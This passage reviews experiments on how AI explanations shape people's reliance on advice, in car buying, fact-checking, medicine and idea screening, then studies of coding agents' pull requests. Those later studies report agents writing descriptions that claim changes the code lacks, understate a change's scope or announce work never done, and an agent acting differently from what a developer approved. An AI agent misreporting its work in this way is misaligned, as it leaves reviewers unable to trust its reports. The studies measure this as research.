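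The AI was right about 75% of the cars, according to three automotive experts. The table gives the results for each group of 60 people, with discrimination calculated from the two columns before it.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.12 | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.09 | 63.1% |
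| Combined verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.12 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.13 | 66.9% |

This resembles the invented 100-case example near the start of this report. Correct decisions rose by about five points from the simplest display to the fullest, but discrimination hardly changed. The rise came mostly from people following the AI more often. Even with the fullest display, they were right less than 75% of the time, which is what they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

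With the groups combined, explanations significantly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which wasn't a significant change. Mishra and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that explanations helped people accept good advice without making them accept bad advice. When they tested whether explanations affected right and wrong advice differently, they found no significant difference. By the calculation used in the table, discrimination rose from about 0.10 to 0.12, which could easily be chance.

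Showing the separate verdicts had a similar but more worrying effect. People followed more of the right advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8% instead of 41.9%), and both changes were significant. The extra verdicts changed people's behaviour when the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion, but not when they conflicted.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. This let them show that agreement persuades people even when it has no bearing on whether the advice is right. Trusting two assessments that agree is usually sensible, though, and the experiment can't show how people would do in a setting where conflict does make the AI more likely to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what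 the conflict means for the AI's reliability. That would tell people how far to trust the advice when they see a conflict, but the experiment didn't test the idea.

### Explaining uncertainty and providing evidence

A more direct approach is to explain why the AI is uncertain and let people inspect its evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people that did both. The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the over-reliance result mentioned earlier comes from the same participants.

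Each participant saw eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The language model Qwen2.5-14B labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

The explanations came in three versions. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the AI's answer. In the windmill case, the reason was that the claim misrepresents a quotation, which went on to say that a windmill on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it. An uncertainty explanation listed the passages that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. The third version only restated the verdict and the percentage.

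| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 0.39 | 4.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.37 | 5.12 |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.37 | 4.70 |

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to help most. These explanations may not have helped more partly because they were hard to follow, as some participants complained. In the windmill case, a headline denied that a professor had made the claim. The explanation cited this headline as a reason for more certainty, then cited a fragment of it as a reason for less.

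The researchers call the third version "no explanation", but it resembles a placebic explanation because it appeared where an explanation would and gave no reasons. People still rated it 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness and reported using it in 34% of their decisions. The verdict explanations scored significantly higher, at 5.12, but didn't significantly change people's reliance. The comparison is imperfect because the restatement included the AI's certainty, which some participants used as a cue.

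That cue was misleading here, because the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below it. As with the car verdicts that agreed, people reacted to a signal that would normally be informative but wasn't in this experiment.

Participants used the evidence much more than anything else. They reported relying on it in 68% of decisions, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents on the same screen helped. In an early version of the task, which asked whether each claim was true, people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question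 and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

Explanations seem to have partly replaced this checking. Of the people who saw only the restatement, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw reasons. The groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so the explanations may have saved people some reading without making their judgments much worse. This might not have held if the explanations had summarised the evidence badly. The documents left out the names of their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

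Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence has powerful effects on decisions, but their experiment can't establish this because every group had the evidence. Discrimination was nearly 0.4, compared with 0.1 in the car study, but the tasks were too different for that gap to show what the evidence contributed. People in the fact-checking study could also choose "do more research" whenever they had doubts, so they could reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. An experiment that gave the evidence to only some participants would be a better test.

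### Explanations that address the reader's own answer

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's recommendation without addressing what the reader would have chosen instead. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one option over another. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes such explanations for a task about recommending physical exercise.

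The system uses one model to choose the exercise to recommend and a second to predict what an average person would choose. It then finds how the two choices differ, and a language model turns these differences into an explanation. The explanation leaves out the considerations on which the two choices are equally good, so it can be short and still complete.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw ordinary explanations that listed all the reasons for the AI's recommendation. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which compared the recommendation with the predicted human choice, with a random alternative, or with the person's own first answer.

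People who saw the comparison with the predicted choice improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is encouraging because Spitzer and colleagues, in their study of buildings, found that correct explanations did not clearly improve people's later accuracy. Comparing the recommendation with a random alternative seemed to work less well than comparing it with the predicted choice, but the difference was only marginally significant. If the difference is real, an explanation helps more when it addresses a mistake that people are likely to make.

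Participants learned about as much and were about as accurate when they were asked for their own answer first as when the system predicted their choice, but they felt less competent and less in control. People may avoid a tool that makes them feel this way.

Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only over a short period, and they call for research on whether it lasts. Greater skill also doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at telling good AI recommendations from bad ones. It should help over time, since someone who knows more about exercise is better able to notice a bad recommendation, but the main results don't directly show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

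### Whether people read explanations

Even a well-designed explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), who also ran the Eurovision experiment, discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Each group saw either no explanation or one in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

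In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation. It told participants to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention, but 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds considering the AI's suggestion and explanation.

The researchers admit that they designed the test badly. They placed it in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was correct and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to keep reading. Those who did notice the instruction may have been reluctant to give an answer they knew was wrong. The test shows that most people don't read every explanation in full, but not that they never read any.

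The timing data suggest that people read selectively. They took about four times as long over their final answer with a paragraph of text as with no explanation, about three times as long with a bar chart, and nearly twice as long with highlighting. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent a little over half as long as when it disagreed. Reading less when the AI agrees is a reasonable way to save effort, but a person who makes the same mistake as the AI will probably miss the warning signs in its explanation.

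Spending longer didn't lead to better decisions.

| Time spent on the final decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

People probably spent longest on the hardest cases, so the table doesn't show that reading did harm. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. Spillner and colleagues infer that participants got useful information from the suggestions and the explanations. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people could have reached the same accuracy by following its suggestions and ignoring the explanations.

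To prevent this kind of skimming, Marusich and colleagues made their explanations appear one word at a time, and Mishra and colleagues kept people on each listing for at least 20 seconds. These measures make it easier to find out how an explanation affects someone who reads it, but they also make the experiments less like ordinary use, where people can click "accept" as soon as the answer appears.

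## Studies of clinicians and other professionals

In the bird study, expertise only partly protected people from wrong answers with convincing explanations. Medicine is a harder test of expertise, because even specialists often disagree about the best option for a patient.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians in the United States, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases. Five had no AI recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had a wrong one. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favor other drugs.

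The recommendations appeared in four ways:

- with no explanation
- with a placebic explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on diagnosis codes
- with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation
- with prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia

The lists of features named real details of the case, but they could not be faithful to any model because the researchers simulated the AI. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Clinicians' choices scored an average of 0.357 without a recommendation. The table shows their average scores when they received a recommendation.

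| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebic | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When it was wrong and came with a list of features, clinicians scored 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they scored without AI. Wrong recommendations with no explanation also lowered the score, to 0.298. The remaining difference of 0.036 is smaller than the margin of error for each score, which is about 0.05 at 95% confidence. The study therefore shows that explanations didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it doesn't show that the list of features made wrong advice more harmful.

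Correct recommendations raised clinicians' average score only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. The correct drug always scored 1, so clinicians chose it in at most 38% of those cases. A clinician who accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, would have scored 0.667 overall. The clinicians' caution is understandable, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how reliable the AI was. Despite this caution, wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

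Familiarity with machine learning didn't help either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the AI's drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to be more confident and to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but they also tended to score lower. These correlations were weak, but they are a reason not to treat professionals' ratings of an AI as evidence that they make good decisions with it.

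### Doses with no agreed right answer

Some treatments have no agreed correct answer against which to score doctors' decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, the treatment of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that had most influenced them.

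The study measured how far the AI's advice moved prescriptions from those of doctors who received no advice. On average, the AI's recommendation moved fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. For the other drug, the average change was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors took roughly 80 seconds in every condition.

Some participants said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this is a dilemma for designers. An AI may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't know about, but a faithful explanation of such a pattern can look like a mistake, so a doctor can't easily tell whether the AI has found something new or gone wrong.

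The average might also have stayed the same because doctors moved towards the AI's dose when its reasons looked plausible and away from it when they didn't. The experiment didn't vary plausibility, so it can't test this. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other possibilities, including that the recommendation alone had already influenced doctors as much as it could.

Years of experience had almost no relationship with how closely doctors followed the AI. Skill at the specific task may matter more. Nagendran and colleagues describe earlier research in which chest X-ray specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, although it still affected them. They also cite a study in which explanations made non-specialists more accurate at reading X-rays but didn't help specialists. General practitioners see skin problems regularly but don't specialise in them, and in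 a third study only 10% of 50 disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

### Insulin doses with shuffled reasons

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do when a recommendation is sound but its explanation makes no medical sense, which none of the experiments above did. It studied a system that a Shanghai hospital uses to recommend insulin doses. Doctors can open a list of the ten features, or pairs of features, that most affected the recommended dose.

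The system's ordinary explanations were also uneven. In the original version, experts judged only 52.5% of the listed reasons to be fully correct, meaning that the feature and the direction and size of its effect all made medical sense. For one patient, the explanation counted a rise in blood sugar after a cut in insulin as a reason to lower the next dose. The researchers then added medical rules to the software that calculates the explanations. The software still looks for scores that match the dosing model's behaviour, but it now penalises scores that break a rule. This raised the share of fully correct reasons to 74.3%.

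The improvement may have made the explanations less faithful to the model that sets the dose, because the penalty changes only the explanations. If the model does lower the dose when blood sugar rises, the doctor needs to know, but the new explanation is less likely to show it. He and colleagues mainly tested whether the explanations agreed with medical knowledge rather than whether they still matched the model.

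Eight doctors took part in the experiment, four with one to three years of experience and four with slightly more. They set insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between stages. The researchers compared the doctors' doses with those of three specialists.

| Help available | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
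|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The final drop in error was not significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since every doctor went through the stages in the same order with the same patients. Among the more experienced doctors, explanations significantly raised confidence but improved accuracy only modestly.

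In the final stage, the researchers replaced the explanations for ten cases without telling the doctors, but kept the AI's dose the same. They shuffled the features and their effects so that each feature was paired with the wrong effect, and experts checked that none of the results could describe a rare but real situation.

He and colleagues report that the benefit of explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. This is the most direct evidence that nonsensical explanations can harm doctors' work, but it is weak. Eight doctors and ten cases give at most 80 decisions, and the researchers present the result in a chart without a significance test.

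The outcome measure is also a problem because it was a "benefit" score that combined changes in the accuracy of the dose with changes in confidence. A doctor who noticed that the reasons were absurd and became less confident could get a lower score for a sensible reaction. The researchers changed only the reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether doctors can catch a wrong dose.

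The junior doctors' results are still plausible. These doctors gained the most accuracy from the ordinary explanations, probably because they had less knowledge to rely on, which would also make them more vulnerable to bad ones. Cabitza and colleagues found something similar among students given logic puzzles with misleading explanations.

### Why explanations helped untrained readers

The best results in this group of studies come from people with no medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Each worker judged one sentence with no AI, with an AI's answer, or with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation listed the words that had most influenced the AI, such as "normal" and "clear".

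Genc and colleagues describe their main finding as an effect on people whose initial idea was wrong, but they didn't ask anyone for an initial answer. They used the majority answer of about three workers who had judged the same sentence without AI, so the finding is about sentences that untrained readers tend to get wrong. The table shows the share of majority answers that were correct for these sentences.

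| AI's answer | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

With only two possible answers, anyone who gives the wrong answer after wrong advice has followed the AI. Without explanations, the groups followed 76.4% of the AI's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.01. With explanations, they followed 88.9% and 50%, which raised discrimination to 0.39. This gain is much larger than in any of the professional studies, but it rests on only 184 majority answers. For sentences that untrained readers usually got right, explanations had no significant effect.

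When the AI was wrong, its explanation often looked bad. It might call a sentence abnormal because of words such as "left", "canal" or "cochlear nerve", and people don't need medical training to see that "left" is not a sign of disease. Clinicians in the antidepressant study had no such clue, because the listed features were real details of the patient's history and looked relevant whether or not the drug was suitable. Expertise may therefore matter less than whether wrong advice tends to come with visibly bad reasons.

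Doubts were also unusually easy to act on in this task, because a reader who doubts "abnormal" can answer "normal". A psychiatrist who doubts one antidepressant still has to choose among many others.

Another of the paper's claims contradicts its own results. According to the abstract, explanations helped more when the AI was confident, but in the regression results, they roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the AI's confidence was low and had almost no effect when it was high. That would make sense if people mostly need reasons when the AI's confidence is low.

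### Screening ideas for a global competition

A fluent paragraph rarely looks out of place in the way a single word can. An experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested narrative explanations in a real selection process. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 submissions to a 2024 health challenge should go forward. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports 3,002 decisions by these 228 people.

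Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and a recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues describe the rationales as plausible text rather than an account of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation.

The researchers' interpretation of this experiment has changed considerably. In the 2024 version, AI made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. Rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, but when the grounds were subjective, screeners followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The researchers concluded that AI could standardise objective judgments but that subjective ones needed human oversight. A summary from the D^3 Institute at Harvard suggested using AI as a "sounding board" for subjective decisions,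 where rationales had the most influence.

In a 2025 conference abstract, Lane and colleagues reported that screeners made better decisions with AI help than without it, whether or not the AI gave rationales. Rationales made screeners follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions any further. Lane and colleagues also warned that rationales might lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

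In the latest version, as *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it, recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, but the same recommendations with rationales did not. *Innovating with Generative AI* infers that the cleanest design for this kind of screening omits the rationales.

In a pass-or-fail decision, following advice instead of overriding it helps when the advice is right and does equal harm when it is wrong. So if rationales increased compliance without improving decisions, about half of the additional recommendations that people followed must have been wrong. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the study, likewise says that rationales can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person catches and corrects an AI error.

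There are two reasons for caution about the latest result. An improvement that is statistically significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The quality of early-stage ideas is also hard to judge, since nobody knows how the rejected ones would have turned out.

The study is also a weak test of expertise. The 2024 version found similar effects among experts and other screeners, but its experts were people affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and a sponsor may know little about global health.

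The 2024 version also found that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting a submission overrode them more often, especially when they had rationales. This could be a sign of careful checking, but the paper acknowledges that people who already disagreed may have been looking for support. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux argues that people can learn to question and verify AI output. This may well be true, but none of the experiment's three conditions included such training.

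### What clinicians and nurses ask for

Professionals often say they want explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. Facts they already knew, such as the length of a patient's stay, were less useful. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account, and seven asked for explanations that were short, simple and optional. Some thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

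The researchers also showed participants alerts with explanations from two different methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out. Most participants weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was right. This is reasonable for an alert, because staff would examine the patient whichever explanation they saw. But every alert in the exercise was right, and at work a nurse doesn't know in advance whether an alert is right.

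Twelve participants linked their trust to whether the AI agreed with their own reasoning. One senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Agreement is often a good sign, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Relying on agreement also favours systems like the insulin tool, whose developers adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge.

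*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compared what hospital staff said about explanations with what they did. Sixteen people, mostly ward managers, used a program that suggested changes to a shift plan. They accepted or declined twelve suggestions, six of which came with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

Of 49 comments about the explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. Five people said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed. Three participants hadn't noticed the explanations.

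Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that explanations replaced some of the checking people would otherwise have done. They compare this effect to that of placebic explanations, which reassure people regardless of their content.

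That may be too strong. Extra text takes up some viewing time, and the number of seconds people spent on the plan didn't reliably change. The researchers also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so they can't say whether less checking led to worse choices. The similar acceptance rates could even hide an improvement, if people accepted more good suggestions and fewer bad ones.

The same study tested an indication of how certain the AI is, which six of the Australian clinicians had asked for. The program forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, with a shaded band around each line showing the range of likely values. A wide band means high uncertainty, but many participants looked for the band's highest point instead of its widest. On average, participants identified only 44% of the days on which the absence forecast was most uncertain, although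 a note explained how to read the display. Adding a comparison of past forecasts with actual outcomes raised this to 75%, but didn't help with a similar question about the care forecast.

Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 without the bands and 3.94 with them. Lower confidence can be a good response to an uncertain forecast, but these participants often misread how uncertain it was, and their confidence had no significant relationship with how well they answered. One participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

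### The FDA and independent review

American law treats the clinician's own judgment as a safeguard. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on which programs qualify. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

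The antidepressant study suggests that software could meet this condition and still make decisions worse. The clinicians could read the whole case, including a relevant reason to avoid certain drugs. They usually chose something other than the AI's top recommendation, so it was hardly their main basis for deciding, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

A clinician can also review an explanation without reviewing the basis for the recommendation. The doctors who saw shuffled reasons for an insulin dose had a list that looked like the real one but didn't describe how the system had reached the dose. Narratives like GPT-4's at MIT Solve pose a similar problem when a language model writes them without access to its own computation. Clinicians can review the actual basis only if the explanation is faithful, which developers can test but a busy doctor can't.

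These findings don't justify hiding the basis for AI advice from doctors. In the antidepressant study, wrong advice also reduced scores when it came with no explanation, and the MIT Solve evidence for leaving out rationales comes from screening ideas rather than treating patients. Doctors also need facts about the patient and the evidence for a treatment to check the advice.

A better test of independent review would measure how well clinicians tell correct AI recommendations from wrong ones, with and without explanations. Jacobs and colleagues came close to this design, but they reported average scores for the chosen drugs, so readers can't tell how often clinicians accepted the wrong recommendation and how often they rejected it but chose another poor drug.

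## What records of deployed coding agents show

Coding agents leave a public record of how people respond to their explanations. When an agent changes a program, it usually writes both the new code and a description of it, then submits them as a pull request. The project's maintainers can merge the pull request into the program or close it. Reviewers can check the description against the code, but reading a large change takes time, so many rely on the description to decide whether to merge.

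Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains 932,791 requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The two main studies below use a subset of 33,596 requests to more popular projects. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

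Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the description matched the code in 23,247 closed requests. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

match = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task.

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The files part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task part checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. A description scoring below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch. A description that mentions new tests when no test file changed can fall below 0.61 for that reason alone, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.60. But a description that falsely claims to fix a bug can get full marks, because the score doesn't test whether the code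 works.

By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) had a high mismatch with the code. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or fully mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem was claiming changes that the code didn't contain (45.4%). Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were boilerplate or placeholder text. Claiming absent changes accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, whereas Cursor's most common problem was understating the scope (52.8%). Understatement is probably harder for reviewers to catch, because they can look for a new test that a description mentions, but a description that omits a change doesn't tell them where to look.

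The score makes many mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand, and the published accuracy figures imply that they found 42 clear mismatches. The score flagged 31 requests, including 23 of those 42. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of mismatches found, is 0.63 out of a possible 1. If the score were equally accurate on the whole collection, the true number of mismatches would be about 550, or 2.4%. This is only a rough estimate because the 600 requests weren't a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues also chose the 0.61 cutoff using labelled requests, which they acknowledge weakens their estimate of how common mismatches are.

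### Why maintainers rejected mismatched requests

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the requests with a high mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The high-mismatch requests they merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for other merged requests. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents, but the results for individual agents make this less clear.

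| Agent | High mismatch | Merged: others | Merged: mismatched | Hours to merge: others | Hours to merge: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 59.4% | 3.4% | 70.2 | 24.0 |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 73.3% | 67.7% | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 69.3% | 50.0% | 31.4 | 6.1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 87.2% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 38.6 |
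| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 58.3% | 45.5% | 21.8 | 14.4 |
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 80.0% | 28.3% | 16.0 | 55.8 |

Copilot wrote more than half of the mismatched descriptions, and maintainers merged only eight of the pull requests they described. Among the other agents' pull requests, maintainers merged about 62% of those with mismatched descriptions and 83% of the rest, so excluding Copilot shrinks the gap in merge rates from 52 percentage points to about 20. The gap is significant for Copilot and Codex but not for the other three agents, although Claude Code and Devin had too few mismatches for a useful test.

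Gong and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Mismatched requests were still accepted less often and took longer to merge. This is better evidence than the raw gap, but Copilot may still account for much of the average effect across all five agents.

Copilot's results may reflect pull requests that contained no changes. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some agents had apparently announced work they never did. A maintainer may close an empty request because there is nothing to merge, without trusting the agent any less.

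The delay in merging is even less consistent. For Copilot, Claude Code and Devin, mismatched requests merged faster than other requests, though not significantly. The overall average also seems to depend on a few extreme cases. The figures for individual agents cover 112 of the 115 mismatched requests that maintainers merged, and those 112 took about 34 hours on average. For the overall average to reach 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged about five weeks.

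Bad descriptions may also accompany bad code. An agent that misunderstands a task may write the wrong code and then describe the code it should have written. A maintainer who rejects the pull request after reading only the code would add to the gap. The regression adjusted for the amount of code changed but not for its quality.

Even if the descriptions did influence maintainers, rejection may have been the right decision, since a missing change that was promised is a good reason to close a request. Researchers can't calculate discrimination from these records, which don't show which requests deserved merging. Of the 115 mismatched requests that maintainers merged, some may have had good code and a thin description, while in others the description may have misled the reviewer.

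Many rejections reveal little about anyone's judgment. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent requests by reason and found that many had closed without meaningful human review. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected requests, including some by human authors, and found no clear reviewer feedback in 67.9%. Of the 11,048 closed requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which included merged ones, 1,249 had no human comment.

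### Structure and style

A description can match the code and still be hard to read. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared the five agents' writing styles across all 33,596 requests, counting features such as headings, lists, blocks of code, emojis and polite phrases. They report that requests with more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses from reviewers and to be completed sooner.

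Only Codex regularly used headings and lists, so the comparison is largely between Codex and four other agents. Codex also made smaller changes, which are quicker to review. Devin used little structure, yet its pull requests also got fast first responses. Differences between agents explained only about 2% of the variation in how long reviewers took to comment.

| Agent | Merged | Median hours until merged or closed |
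|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 |

The median time for Codex is 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute. Hardly anyone can read a description and review the code in that time. Users may have examined the change inside Codex before opening the request, or they may have merged it without looking. Either way, headings and lists probably don't explain the speed. Codex wrote 72% of the requests in Gong and colleagues' sample, so many of the decisions in that study may not have involved reading the description either. Watanabe and colleagues claim only an association and mention simpler changes and better code as possible explanations.

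Records from before coding agents existed suggest that the content of a pull request description has a modest effect at most. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed about 80,000 of these requests. Most of the recommended elements, such as a statement of the change's purpose, were negligibly related to the request's outcome. Explaining the code was associated with 12% to 21% higher odds of a merge, and asking for a particular kind of feedback with 64% to 72% higher odds. Developers who ask for specific feedback may also be more careful programmers, which could explain the higher odds. Yet 60% of the developers surveyed for the same study called descriptions very or extremely important.

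Reviewers may value descriptions for reasons that merge decisions don't capture, such as having a record for later. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written requests. Beyond a good description, respondents wanted a limited scope, project-specific reasons, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code. The researchers argue that when these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work of explaining and checking the change. Because an agent can write a polished description in seconds, a polished description no longer shows that anyone has understood the change.

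### What developers understand when an agent asks permission

A pull request lets people judge an agent's work after it is done, but agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or delete a file. These requests usually appear on private screens, so researchers have less to analyse and rely more on surveys and simulations. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

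The developers in the study by Salerno and colleagues understood mainly what they could see, such as changed files, logs and output. They were less sure how an agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission and what happened to their data. Some also couldn't tell what an agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once. One developer approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the developer expected.

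To find out what an agent had done, 73.9% of the 115 survey respondents reviewed its changes themselves, and 67.0% read its logs or stated reasoning, which may not reflect its actual reasoning. These checks are useful, but many happen after the action. Someone deciding whether to let an agent delete a folder needs to understand the consequences first.

The survey also asked 107 of the respondents how they handle permission requests:

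| Behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
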